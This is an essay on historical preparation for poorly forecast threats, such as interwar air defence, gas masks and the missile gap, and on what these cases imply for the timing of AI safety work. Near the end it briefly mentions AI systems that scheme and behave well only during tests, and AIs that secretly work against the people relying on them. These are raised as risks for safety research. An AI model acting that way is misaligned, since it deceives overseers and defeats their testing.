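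The best defence of these decisions is that a missile force takes years to build. If the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles had been right, a government that waited for proof would have left its bombers exposed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, made this argument in 1967, saying that with accurate information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, but that what officials knew in 1961 justified their decision.

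This defence justifies some of the preparations much better than others. If the danger was that Soviet missiles would destroy American weapons on the ground, the remedy was to protect those weapons. RAND had said in its 1956 report that merely enlarging an unprotected force would not provide deterrence. Fear of a Soviet first strike was therefore a good reason for submarines, silos, warning radars and bombers on alert, but a weaker reason for matching or exceeding a forecast number of Soviet missiles.

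The defence also does not apply after September 1961, when the United States learned that the gap did not exist. It settled on its force totals after that, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. By then manufacturers, the armed services and members of Congress had an interest in a large force, and the air force was asking for a still larger one. The new information could have saved far more money if the government had been more willing to act on it.

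### The Soviet response

Critics argue that the American build-up pushed the Soviet Union into one of its own. The timing fits their argument. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The next year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, both to put more American cities within reach quickly and to protect Cuba from an American invasion. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

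American intelligence partly recognised this pressure. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, but judged that it was far from willing to accept inferiority. It expected Soviet leaders to compensate with missile defences, protected missiles and submarines. The Soviet Union also built so many intercontinental missiles that it had more than the United States by about 1970. Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that American forecasts had been too low for years.

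The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger and more urgent. The Soviet Union would very likely have built a substantial force anyway, since it had been developing better missiles since the 1950s and its military leaders wanted them. Protecting American missiles gave the Soviet Union less reason to respond than adding more did, because a missile in a silo or submarine is no more dangerous to an opponent than the same missile in the open. But protection and expansion were hard to separate, because each Polaris submarine was hard to destroy and added sixteen missiles.

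## Which kinds of preparation kept their value

American missile forecasts were wrong mainly about numbers, while the defences against Soviet bombers faced a new kind of weapon and a much more powerful bomb. The table compares all eight cases, and its third column sorts forecast failures into five types: errors about the kind of weapon, its date, its scale, the effect of each unit, and whether anyone used it.

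| Case | Forecast | Failures | Prepared | Kept its value | Did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British emergency services | 600,000 dead in sixty days | Date, scale, effect | Hospital beds, evacuation, crowd control | Operating theatres, evacuation, regional offices | Sick patients sent home |
| Gas masks | Gas bombs on cities | Use | About 50 million masks | Little, unless they helped to deter Germany | Cancer among factory workers |
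| RAF bombers | A German knock-out blow, which fear of British bombing would prevent | Date, scale, effect | Bombers for retaliation | The air force itself, aircraft factories, heavy bomber designs | Neglect of army support |
| Fighter control and radar | Bombers from France, later from Germany | Use (France), date and scale (Germany) | Observers, telephone lines, sound mirrors, radar | Nearly everything except the mirrors | Little |
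| Bans and joint control | Bombing, gas, an atomic arms race | Different for each weapon | Treaties and draft treaties | The orbital ban, part of the gas ban, ideas about inspection | Little |
| Szilard's campaign | A German atomic bomb | Scale (Germany built none) | A secret patent, secrecy, an appeal to Roosevelt | Security review of papers | Secrecy that outlasted the war |
| Defence against Soviet bombers | Large fleets carrying atomic bombs | Kind, date, scale, effect | SAGE, the Civil Defence Corps | Real-time computing, fallout posts | Little |
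| Deterring Soviet missiles | 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 | Scale | Alert bombers, silos, submarines, a large missile force | Submarines, alert bombers, warning radars | A larger Soviet build-up |

The last column leaves out wasted money, which was the main loss in some cases, above all SAGE.

Four rules might explain which preparations kept their value, though all four have counterexamples. General capacity stays useful longer than specific equipment. Trials and measurement are useful even when the weapon changes. Preparations fail when planners start treating a rough number as fact. Preparing against an exaggerated threat can itself create a danger.

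### General capacity and specific equipment

The emergency services fit the rule about general capacity best. By October 1944 the hospital scheme included 1,640 hospitals, and the government had extended it beyond the air raid casualties it was planned for (Hansard 1944). Michael Lambert, in an essay for History & Policy, traces the first regional organisation of British health services to this scheme. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, the rest centres and billeting offices of 1940 worked smoothly again in 1944, when flying bombs and then rockets fell on London. The pre-war plans had dealt with neither weapon, but families needed the same help, such as blankets, whichever weapon destroyed their homes. Except for repairing houses, though, 1944 was an easier test than 1940.

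Gas masks also fit the rule, as preparation that did one job well but was worth little in a war without gas. The biologist Haldane wrote in *ARP* (1938) that a wearer would be safe in air containing one part of phosgene per thousand, a single breath of which would probably kill anyone without a mask. Even the treaties fit to some extent. The 1899 gas ban covered only projectiles, so it did not apply to the gas released from cylinders at Ypres. The Geneva Protocol covered gas however it was delivered, and it held up better in Europe.

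Some specialised preparations also kept their value. Chain Home, Britain's early-warning radar network, did almost nothing except detect aircraft, yet it was probably the most valuable thing Britain prepared. It relied only on the safest parts of the forecast, which were that an attacker would have to fly across the sea in a machine that reflected radio waves. It would still have worked if Britain had been wrong about the attacker's nationality, numbers, date of arrival or bomb load. The submarine-launched Polaris missile was just as specialised, and it also depended on few assumptions, mainly that the Soviet Union would be unable to find submarines.

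General capacity has also failed. The Civil Defence Corps could have dealt with many kinds of disaster, but not one sixty times as large as the one it had trained for. Secrecy among physicists could in principle have worked against any rival, but Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the much stricter secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

A better question is therefore which of the five forecast errors a preparation can withstand. A gas mask is still useful if the attack comes late or is smaller than expected, but not if nobody uses gas. An ambulance service is still useful if the forecast is wrong about the kind of weapon, but not if it is hugely wrong about the weapon's effect. Almost any change of plan would have robbed the RAF's light bombers of 1934 of their value, but the factories that built them could switch to other aircraft. SAGE is harder to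 classify because it was a very specific system whose computing methods outlasted it, and hardly anyone had funded it for the sake of those methods.

### Trials that paid and trials that misled

Britain's fighter defences are the best evidence for the value of trials, and the RAF's bombers show the harm of not testing. The Daventry test and the Biggin Hill interceptions were cheap, and the RAF acted on the results. The sound mirror trials kept Britain from building a whole chain of mirrors before radar arrived. The Pacific bomb tests gave Strath's group much firmer evidence than the planners of 1937 had, and satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap.

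But measurement also misled people. Reports from a few raids on Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War led British planners to raise a casualty estimate that was already far too high. In 1934 the Air Staff had suggested that delayed-action bombs might make up as much as half of the high explosive. *The Expected Attack* quotes reports from Spain in 1938 that such bombs "presented no problems", yet unexploded bombs later drove many Londoners into rest centres. In Germany, Bothe's measurement of impure graphite made carbon look like a worse moderator than it is.

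Some good measurements had no effect because they did not reach other offices. In May 1938 a senior RAF officer admitted that British crews had bombed very inaccurately in an exercise. Yet by 1939 the Air Ministry expected German crews to bomb more precisely than it had assumed in 1931. It thought a squadron of 27 aircraft might drop forty tons from 20,000 feet into a square a quarter of a mile on each side, and civil defence planners used this figure to estimate what their services would need. The air force completed SAGE even though the Sky Shield exercises had exposed its weaknesses two years earlier.

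Three conditions seem to separate the useful trials from the others. The sample has to be large enough, as it was in the later Barcelona figures, which covered nearly the whole war. The trial has to be able to produce an unwelcome result, which the RAF's bombing exercises of 1927–35 hardly could, since the Air Staff took even faulty exercises as confirmation. Somebody has to be ready to act on the result, as Dowding was when he made radar funding depend on detecting an echo.

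Even a good trial can settle only some questions. Tests in Britain could show that a mask's filter stopped phosgene, but not whether Germany would drop the gas. Treaties are even harder to test, so the attempted bans are poor evidence for or against this rule.

### How rough numbers harden

The figure of 50 casualties a ton is the clearest example of a guess that was later taken as fact. According to *The Expected Attack*, the experts who produced such estimates knew they were speculative, but the people who used them came to treat them as almost beyond question. This was more likely because the estimates came from separate bodies (the Air Staff, the Home Office and the Industrial Intelligence Centre, which covered German production), and an official working out how many beds or coffins to order could not check any of them.

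The same thing happened with property. *The Expected Consequences* reports that a committee on compensation had two figures from the First World War for the damage done per ton of bombs, £14,250 for the whole war and £35,000 for the twelve months to May 1918. It used the higher one and forecast £550 million of damage in the first three weeks of a new war. To do that much damage at that rate, Germany would have had to drop about 15,700 tons, or some 750 tons a day. But officials underestimated how many houses a ton of bombs would damage and how many people it would make homeless. Because they had also greatly overestimated injuries, a general habit of caution would not have corrected their figures.

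The British Cabinet set a target of 1,512 aircraft to match a German force that did not yet exist, and American planners relied on a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles.

A poor estimate did not always ruin the preparation based on it. The Cabinet set its target for hospital beds at what it thought the country could manage, so a lower casualty forecast might have produced much the same scheme. *Hospitals for War Victims*, another chapter of the official history, finds that the amount of accommodation never became a really serious problem. Strath's figure of ten hydrogen bombs was also a guess, but a figure of five would have led to nearly the same conclusions. The Biggin Hill trials produced useful methods, although their assumption of ten minutes' warning before bombers reached the coast was only a rough expectation. The number of masks depended on the size of the population, which was well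 known. In the debate about the atomic bomb, the mistake was to ignore a good estimate, Bush and Conant's warning that other countries could catch up within four years.

A wrong estimate does more damage the more closely a decision depends on it. Planners can test this by halving the estimate and asking whether they would still make the same decision. If the Home Office had halved both the tonnage and the deaths per ton, the expected deaths would have fallen by three-quarters, and it might never have contemplated burning bodies in lime. Refuge rooms and submarines would have made sense even if the forecast attack had been halved or doubled.

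### Exaggerated threats

The American missile build-up is the strongest case of preparation adding to the danger. The United States built a large force partly to counter Soviet missiles that did not exist, which gave the Soviet Union more reason to build them. The British bomber programme of 1934 may have had a similar effect, because Hitler responded by speeding up rearmament, though he would surely have rearmed anyway. Fear of a knock-out blow also made disarmament harder.

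A government's preparations can also harm its own people without provoking anyone. British hospitals sent home seriously ill patients to make room for casualties who did not come. The deaths among mask workers are weaker evidence, because many probably resulted from making masks for the armed forces. Szilard's warning about a German bomb may have helped start an arms race, but its effect was probably slight if Wellerstein is right that the letter to Roosevelt changed little.

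But an exaggerated threat sometimes led to useful preparations. Hardly anyone in the British government expected a war with France in the 1920s, yet planning for one produced the air defence network that Britain used against Germany. Alarming casualty figures helped end the quarrel over hospitals. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) gives a later example. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and concern about their spread led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other controls.

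The value of a preparation seems to depend most on whether a rival can see it as a threat and whether the government can undo it. Radar and hospitals threatened nobody. But defensive measures are not always harmless. Macmillan may have held back from evacuating cities in 1962 because it would have looked like preparation for war. SAGE and the Civil Defence Corps had faults, but there is little sign that they provoked the Soviet Union.

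### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that distrusts early forecasts and waits until it understands a weapon may find that the weapon has become hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the motor car. Its design could easily have been altered in 1908, but nobody could foresee the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol.

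The American missile force followed this pattern closely. When Kennedy expanded production in early 1961, he could still have chosen a smaller force, but he did not know how few missiles the Soviet Union had. By the end of that year he knew, but too many people had an interest in a large force for him to choose a smaller one.

The history of bombing was worse than the dilemma suggests, because governments lost the chance to control the weapon before they gained the knowledge that delay was supposed to bring. Most great powers accepted a ban on bombing from balloons in 1899 but did not join another in 1907, although hardly anyone had learned anything about bombing in between.

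*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. One reason is that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A factory may use a new process, for example, but produce smoke whose chemistry is known. Homelessness in the Blitz was also a familiar kind of harm. Nobody in 1938 knew how many bombs would fall, but people already knew that explosives destroy houses and that those who lose their homes need shelter. Officials could have planned for this without a better forecast.

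Control can also last longer than Collingridge suggests. The article gives nuclear power and civil aviation as examples, where relatively few technically competent organisations run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of safety. Poison gas was a mature weapon by 1925, yet countries that had it still refrained from using it on each other in Europe.

### Keeping options open

Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. In *Winning the Next War*, the political scientist Stephen Rosen distinguishes two ways military planners can do this, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarises. One is to build something adaptable, such as an aircraft carrier, whose aircraft can change over the years. The other is to build and test prototypes to gain information, and to put off mass production. The United States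 took the second approach with guided missiles after 1945.

A simple example illustrates the value of the second method. Burton Klein, an economist at RAND, imagined a system that costs $100 million to develop and an early round of work, costing $15–20 million, that removes much of the uncertainty (Klein, 1962, in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*). Suppose the system has a 30 per cent chance of working and would be worth $250 million if it did. A government that commits at once can expect to lose $25 million, because it spends $100 million for an expected return of $75 million (30 per cent of $250 million).

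Now suppose the government first pays an extra $15 million for a trial that reveals whether the system will work. In seven cases out of ten, it stops there. In the other three, it proceeds and gains 250 minus 100, or $150 million, before the cost of the trial. The expected gain is 0.3 × 150 − 15, or $30 million. The trial doesn't improve the system, but it is worth having because the government can still decide not to proceed after seeing the result.

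Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some forecast of how often things will go wrong and how badly. This is correct, but the forecast can be very rough when the trial is cheap. In the example, paying for the trial is better than either committing at once or doing nothing whenever the chance of failure is between 15 and 90 per cent, so a planner doesn't need to know whether it is 40 or 80 per cent.

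Klein's evidence, from about fifty case studies, mostly of American military projects, suggests that failure, or at least surprise, was common. In a group of six fighter aircraft, three ended up in roles quite different from those planned, and only one kept both its planned components and its planned role. Of 24 weapon projects, three finished with the engine first chosen for them. A preliminary model of a jet engine cost $5–15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study. Without one, serious problems could appear after $150 million had been spent. Klein and William Meckling had earlier recommended, in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, that developers start on a course consistent with many possible products and narrow it as they learn.

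This has two limits. Frederic Scherer, an economist who commented on Klein's paper, pointed out that people working on a project learn some things faster than others. Klein separated uncertainty about a system's cost from uncertainty about whether anyone will need it, and a trial mostly reduces the first.

The other limit is lead time. If waiting for the trial makes the system late and cuts its value from $250 million to $150 million, the whole gain from waiting disappears. The heavy bombers that the Air Staff specified in 1936 took roughly five years to reach service, so to keep that option open Britain had to pay for the slow part early and leave the quick decisions until later. It did the reverse when preparing for people made homeless by bombing. In the winter of 1939–40 it sold blankets to France and cancelled contracts for camp beds. Keeping them would have cost little, and officials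 could still have decided later where to open rest centres.

### Eight remembered cases

These eight cases are weak evidence for any general rule. They are mostly British and American, and four of them (the hospitals, masks, bombers and fighters of the 1930s) were different responses to much the same British forecast of a knock-out blow. Those four are therefore better evidence about responses than about forecasting. Including other countries' preparations, such as Switzerland's National Redoubt, a system of mountain defences, might have led to different conclusions.

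The cases are also ones that people remember. Radar is famous because it worked and because a dramatic battle followed. A preparation that quietly prevented an attack, or failed without drama, might be forgotten. Researchers who look for precedents have the same problem. Vermeer chose four technologies mainly because influential people were already using them as models. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) drew on a wider search, which included online research, asking colleagues and a bounty for leads, but one researcher spent only about thirty minutes on each of twenty cases. None scored higher than Szilard's campaign as an example of acting early without feedback, but the ratings were so uncertain that more than half of the cases might belong above it.

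Nobody can rerun these events without the preparation, so its effects are uncertain. Kennedy's forecast may have been too high from the start, or it may have proved wrong because governments acted on it. The effects of gas masks and nuclear deterrence are uncertain for the same reason.

The suggestion that preparations should depend only on the safest parts of a forecast came from the radar and Polaris cases, so it fits them well and needs testing on other cases. The safest parts are also easier to identify in hindsight, and a planner in 1935 might not have agreed about which they were.

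The case for trials is the strongest of the four, because their effects can often be seen within a single project, without guessing how a war would otherwise have gone. It also has some support outside these cases from Klein's projects and from AI Impacts, which found useful feedback even where it had expected very little. The preference for general capacity is a reasonable default, but a specific device that depends on little can be better. The warning about rough numbers applies mainly to decisions whose size depends on the number. The claim about exaggerated threats is the least certain, because it relies heavily on the missile build-up, and the Soviet Union would probably have built a large force anyway.

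## Arguments about when to do AI safety work

AI safety work is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm from acting against their developers' intentions. People have argued for more than a decade about how much of it to do before such systems exist. Like the interwar planners, they must choose between preparing early for a danger they understand poorly and preparing later with less time.

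### What gains from waiting

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which compares early and late work against dangers that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. His case for delay was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spent ten years making one kind of self-improving AI safer might then learn that another kind mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

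He gave four reasons for doing some work early all the same.

- Course setting: if a field is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner improves more of the work that follows.
- Self-improvement: training, or a better-run organisation, pays off for longer if it comes early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to proceed in steps, just as builders cannot start a skyscraper's second storey before the first, and adding people at the end does not make up for lost years.

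Ord was least sure about serial depth because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. Britain's fighter control is a longer example, since the RAF had been developing it for more than ten years before radar.

Ord therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the decade to 2024, and more research on specific risks after that. He allowed that some technical research should come early, to find out whether a risk was credible or to win the field academic respect. His timetable relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Even on that timetable, the period for mostly general preparation is over.

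### Planning for early arrival

Ord's argument leaves out the possibility that the danger arrives well before the expected date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this possibility deserves more effort than its probability alone would suggest. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on its safety can help, so each of them matters more than they would if AI came late and many people had decades to make it safe.

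Cotton-Barratt called AI "soon" if it arrived within 20 years and "later" if it took 20 to 70. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. An extra year of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1/w, where w is all the work the problem will ever receive. The value of work aimed at early arrival (S), relative to work aimed at late arrival (L), is

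(p(S)/p(L)) × (n(S)/n(L)) × (w(L)/w(S))

where p is the probability of each scenario and n measures how well people can aim their work at it now. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates of the three ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

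A second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work in proportion to what has been done, so that work on both problems grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was three times as much for late arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

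The estimates varied too much for either result to be very reliable. Combining the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both scenarios deserved attention, probably through separate efforts, and that early arrival might be getting too little. He suspected that people avoid preparing for an unlikely early date because they will usually look silly afterwards.

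His "soon" period runs to about 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by then as later would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other medians stayed the same, both models would then favour preparing for early arrival, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But those medians have surely changed too, since many more people now work on the problem.

Donors also have to choose when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably be spending more now. Cotton-Barratt's warning that unforeseen events can ruin long-term preparations also applies to saving. Funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible, grew by roughly 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, which might seem a reason to save. But one of the funders the paper names was the FTX Foundation, whose money came from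 a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model, purely illustrative, combines the two arguments. Suppose a unit of early work has relevance r₁, meaning the share of its effort that turns out to address the real problem, and also builds capacity worth an extra fraction g. The same unit of later work has a higher relevance, r₂, but comes too late with probability p. Starting now is better if

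r₁(1 + g) > (1 − p)r₂

If r₁ = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.7, early work is worth 0.45. Later work is worth 0.56 when p is 0.2, so waiting is better, but only 0.42 when p is 0.4, so starting now is better. The two are equal when p is about 0.36. The table shows how this threshold changes when r₂ stays at 0.7.

| Early work | r₁ | g | Starting now wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.3 | 0.5 | 36% |
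| Builds no capacity | 0.3 | 0 | 57% |
| A tenth as relevant as later work, and builds no capacity | 0.07 | 0 | 90% |
| Builds a lot of capacity | 0.3 | 1.5 | Always wins |

The third row is close to Ord's guess about specific research in 2014. If that guess was correct, it was right to delay such research unless disaster was very likely to come first.

The model treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas diminishing returns favour doing some of each. It also assumes that early work is always finished in time and never does harm. It leaves out what people learn from early work about whether to continue, which was the main value of the cheap trials in Klein's weapon projects. Finally, it treats g and p as independent, although a short deadline raises p but also leaves less time to use any new capacity. A government that expects AI in three years gains little from founding a university department,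 but it may gain from research on systems that already exist.

### Few precedents for early success

A more sceptical argument doubts that early work succeeds at all. AI Impacts lists six features that people have attributed to AI safety efforts:

- the problem is unlike earlier ones;
- most leading scientists are unconcerned;
- the prediction is complicated;
- the remedy is useful only against the predicted problem;
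- those working on it get little feedback;
- they begin at least fifteen years ahead.

Very few successful efforts have had all six, so perhaps AI safety efforts will fail too.

The conclusion depends on why the successes are few. Such efforts may usually fail, or people may rarely make them. If each of the six features independently applied to half of all efforts to reduce risks, only one effort in 64 would have all six, and a short list of successes would be weak evidence about the success rate. AI Impacts leaves open which explanation is right. It regards Szilard's secret patent, which achieved little, as a reasonably good example of the class, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

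People can also avoid some of these features by choosing work with several uses, as Ord advised, and projects that give them feedback. Other features no longer describe AI well. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that safety researchers and chief executives worry about controlling superhuman AI, and few people who expect it soon are working fifteen years ahead. The argument is a fair reason to distrust narrow plans that nobody can test for decades, but it is much weaker against research on systems that people can already study.

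### How much time is left

The probability that safety work comes too late depends on how fast AI improves. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon at around 110 minutes for the best systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

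If the horizon now doubles slightly faster, every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Britain took 80 weeks to make 40 million gas masks. In that time the horizon would grow about 35-fold, so a safety measure that took as long to prepare would have to work on systems far more capable than those its designers had tested.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person new to the project, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and its November update added much longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human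 times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters little for planning, because with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it would shift the date of any given horizon by only about four months.

Evidence from inside companies is a more serious challenge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If practical ability were growing as fast as the trend, gaps of this size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that practical ability is both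 lower and growing more slowly.

Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On test design, newer models are "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

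AI research may be speeding up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. If that pace holds, anyone who plans from the older one will have about half the time they expect. Lead times of a few years, which were ordinary for masks, radar and bombers, now look dangerously long for many safety measures, even if Naam is right about practical work.

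### Leaving the work to AI systems

If AI can soon do much of the research, people could leave a large part of AI safety work to AI. This is an extreme version of Ord's case for delay, since the later workers would be far more numerous and would know what the most advanced systems look like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, has made the best-known case for trying to automate alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith 2025) argues that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe might take a great deal of work in a short time. If AI speeds up the building of more powerful systems while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, safety will fall behind. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can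 greatly speed up safety work but people can still keep it from taking control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends handing the work to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate it, and stresses that these AIs must not be secretly scheming against the people who rely on them.

Carlsmith admits that automation could fail in many ways. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent, and that people already miss errors in what models produce. METR's results on judgement add to this worry, because a mistaken argument about safety is harder to detect than a program that crashes. People therefore have to develop ways of checking AI's safety research before handing that research over to AI, and cannot leave this first step to systems they don't yet have reason to trust.

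Adding AI labour also speeds up progress less than proportionally. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have been made. Safety research that depends on large experiments would face the same limit. Developers who plan to automate such research would have to reserve both AI researchers and computing power for it.

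MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems can wait for superintelligence if AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade. They think some can, such as drug discovery, because searching for drugs by hand now achieves little if AI will soon do it much faster. Other problems arise before superintelligence is available to help, such as a small group trying to seize power with only moderately advanced AI. Some remedies also take years even with superintelligent advice, because governments have to negotiate treaties and voters have to replace officials.

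MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, and could commit now to sharing. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree, so agreements like this are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The balloon declarations of 1899 and 1907 give this some support, since countries lost interest in a ban once they expected to gain from the weapon. A promise to share would be much harder to make believable than to draft.

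### Waiting for evidence before regulating

People who want more evidence before governments regulate AI can also appeal to nearsightedness, because a rule written for the wrong technology imposes burdens and may miss the real danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a government that waits until it is certain of an intelligence explosion will have waited too long. They compare such a government to someone who tries to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They add that much preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary.

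This argument is convincing for preparations such as training civil servants to use advanced AI. It is less convincing for rules that delay or block new systems, because these have drawbacks whether or not the danger is real. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that such regulation would probably need international agreement, since otherwise it could favour countries that don't adopt it.

Emergency preparedness is a compromise in which governments arrange in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears, and keep the staff, legal powers and supplies ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. An agreed trigger guards against treating each small advance as unremarkable, but it helps only if the response is faster than the danger. If a law took two years to come into force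 after the trigger, a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to tell when a trigger has been met. One of its thresholds is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's public report, thought it already had. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A trigger intended for governments would need to rest on evidence that governments can see.

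### AI is not an enemy's weapon

Someone might object that none of the history applies, because AI is not a weapon in an enemy's hands. Unlike British officials facing German bombers, AI developers can alter, test or withhold the systems they worry about. Much AI safety work is therefore closer to making an aircraft airworthy than to building shelters. This objection is substantial, because it means that early work could remove the danger at its source, which air raid precautions never could, and that researchers can learn from existing systems instead of guessing at a rival's plans.

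Other differences make the problem harder. A gas shell behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing a mask, but an AI system that was scheming might behave well only during tests. Retaliation, which probably did more than masks to prevent gas attacks, has no obvious counterpart against an AI system. AI is also useful in ordinary life, so restricting it means giving up more than a weapon. The closest precedent is civil aviation at the Geneva conference, where governments would not risk crippling a useful industry to get rid of bombers.

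The comparison holds better for competition between companies or countries. Each may hurry because it expects a rival to build powerful AI first, and may overestimate how close the rival is, as Americans overestimated Soviet missiles. Lead time is also a problem whoever builds the system, because people have to begin some work before they know what they will face. Experiments on AI systems are much better evidence than the history of bombers for judging whether a particular method makes AI safe.

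## How early AI safety work has held up

Much AI safety research began when few people expected the leading systems to be large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. So the early work was often wrong about what kind of system would be built, and sometimes about when. Nobody knows yet whether the most powerful systems will be safe, so for now the best measure of this work is how much of it people were using in 2025 and 2026.

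### The theory of ideal agents

MIRI, the nonprofit that published the study of Szilard, started in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says it turned to safety around 2003. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its mathematical research programme. Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, but expected the research to help whether such AI arrived in ten years or a hundred.

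Some early AI safety researchers argued that building an AI that reliably pursues good goals takes theory that isn't needed to build a dangerous one, and compared the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches through every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers needed the idea before they could design good shortcuts and explain why those shortcuts worked.

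One problem Soares and Fallenstein wanted to solve concerns prediction. In a 1964 model by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, an agent receives a 0 or a 1 from its environment at each step and predicts the next one, giving more weight to simpler explanations. The model treats the agent and its environment as separate, but a real computer is part of the world it has to predict. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to define the prediction problem for such a machine and how to judge its answers.

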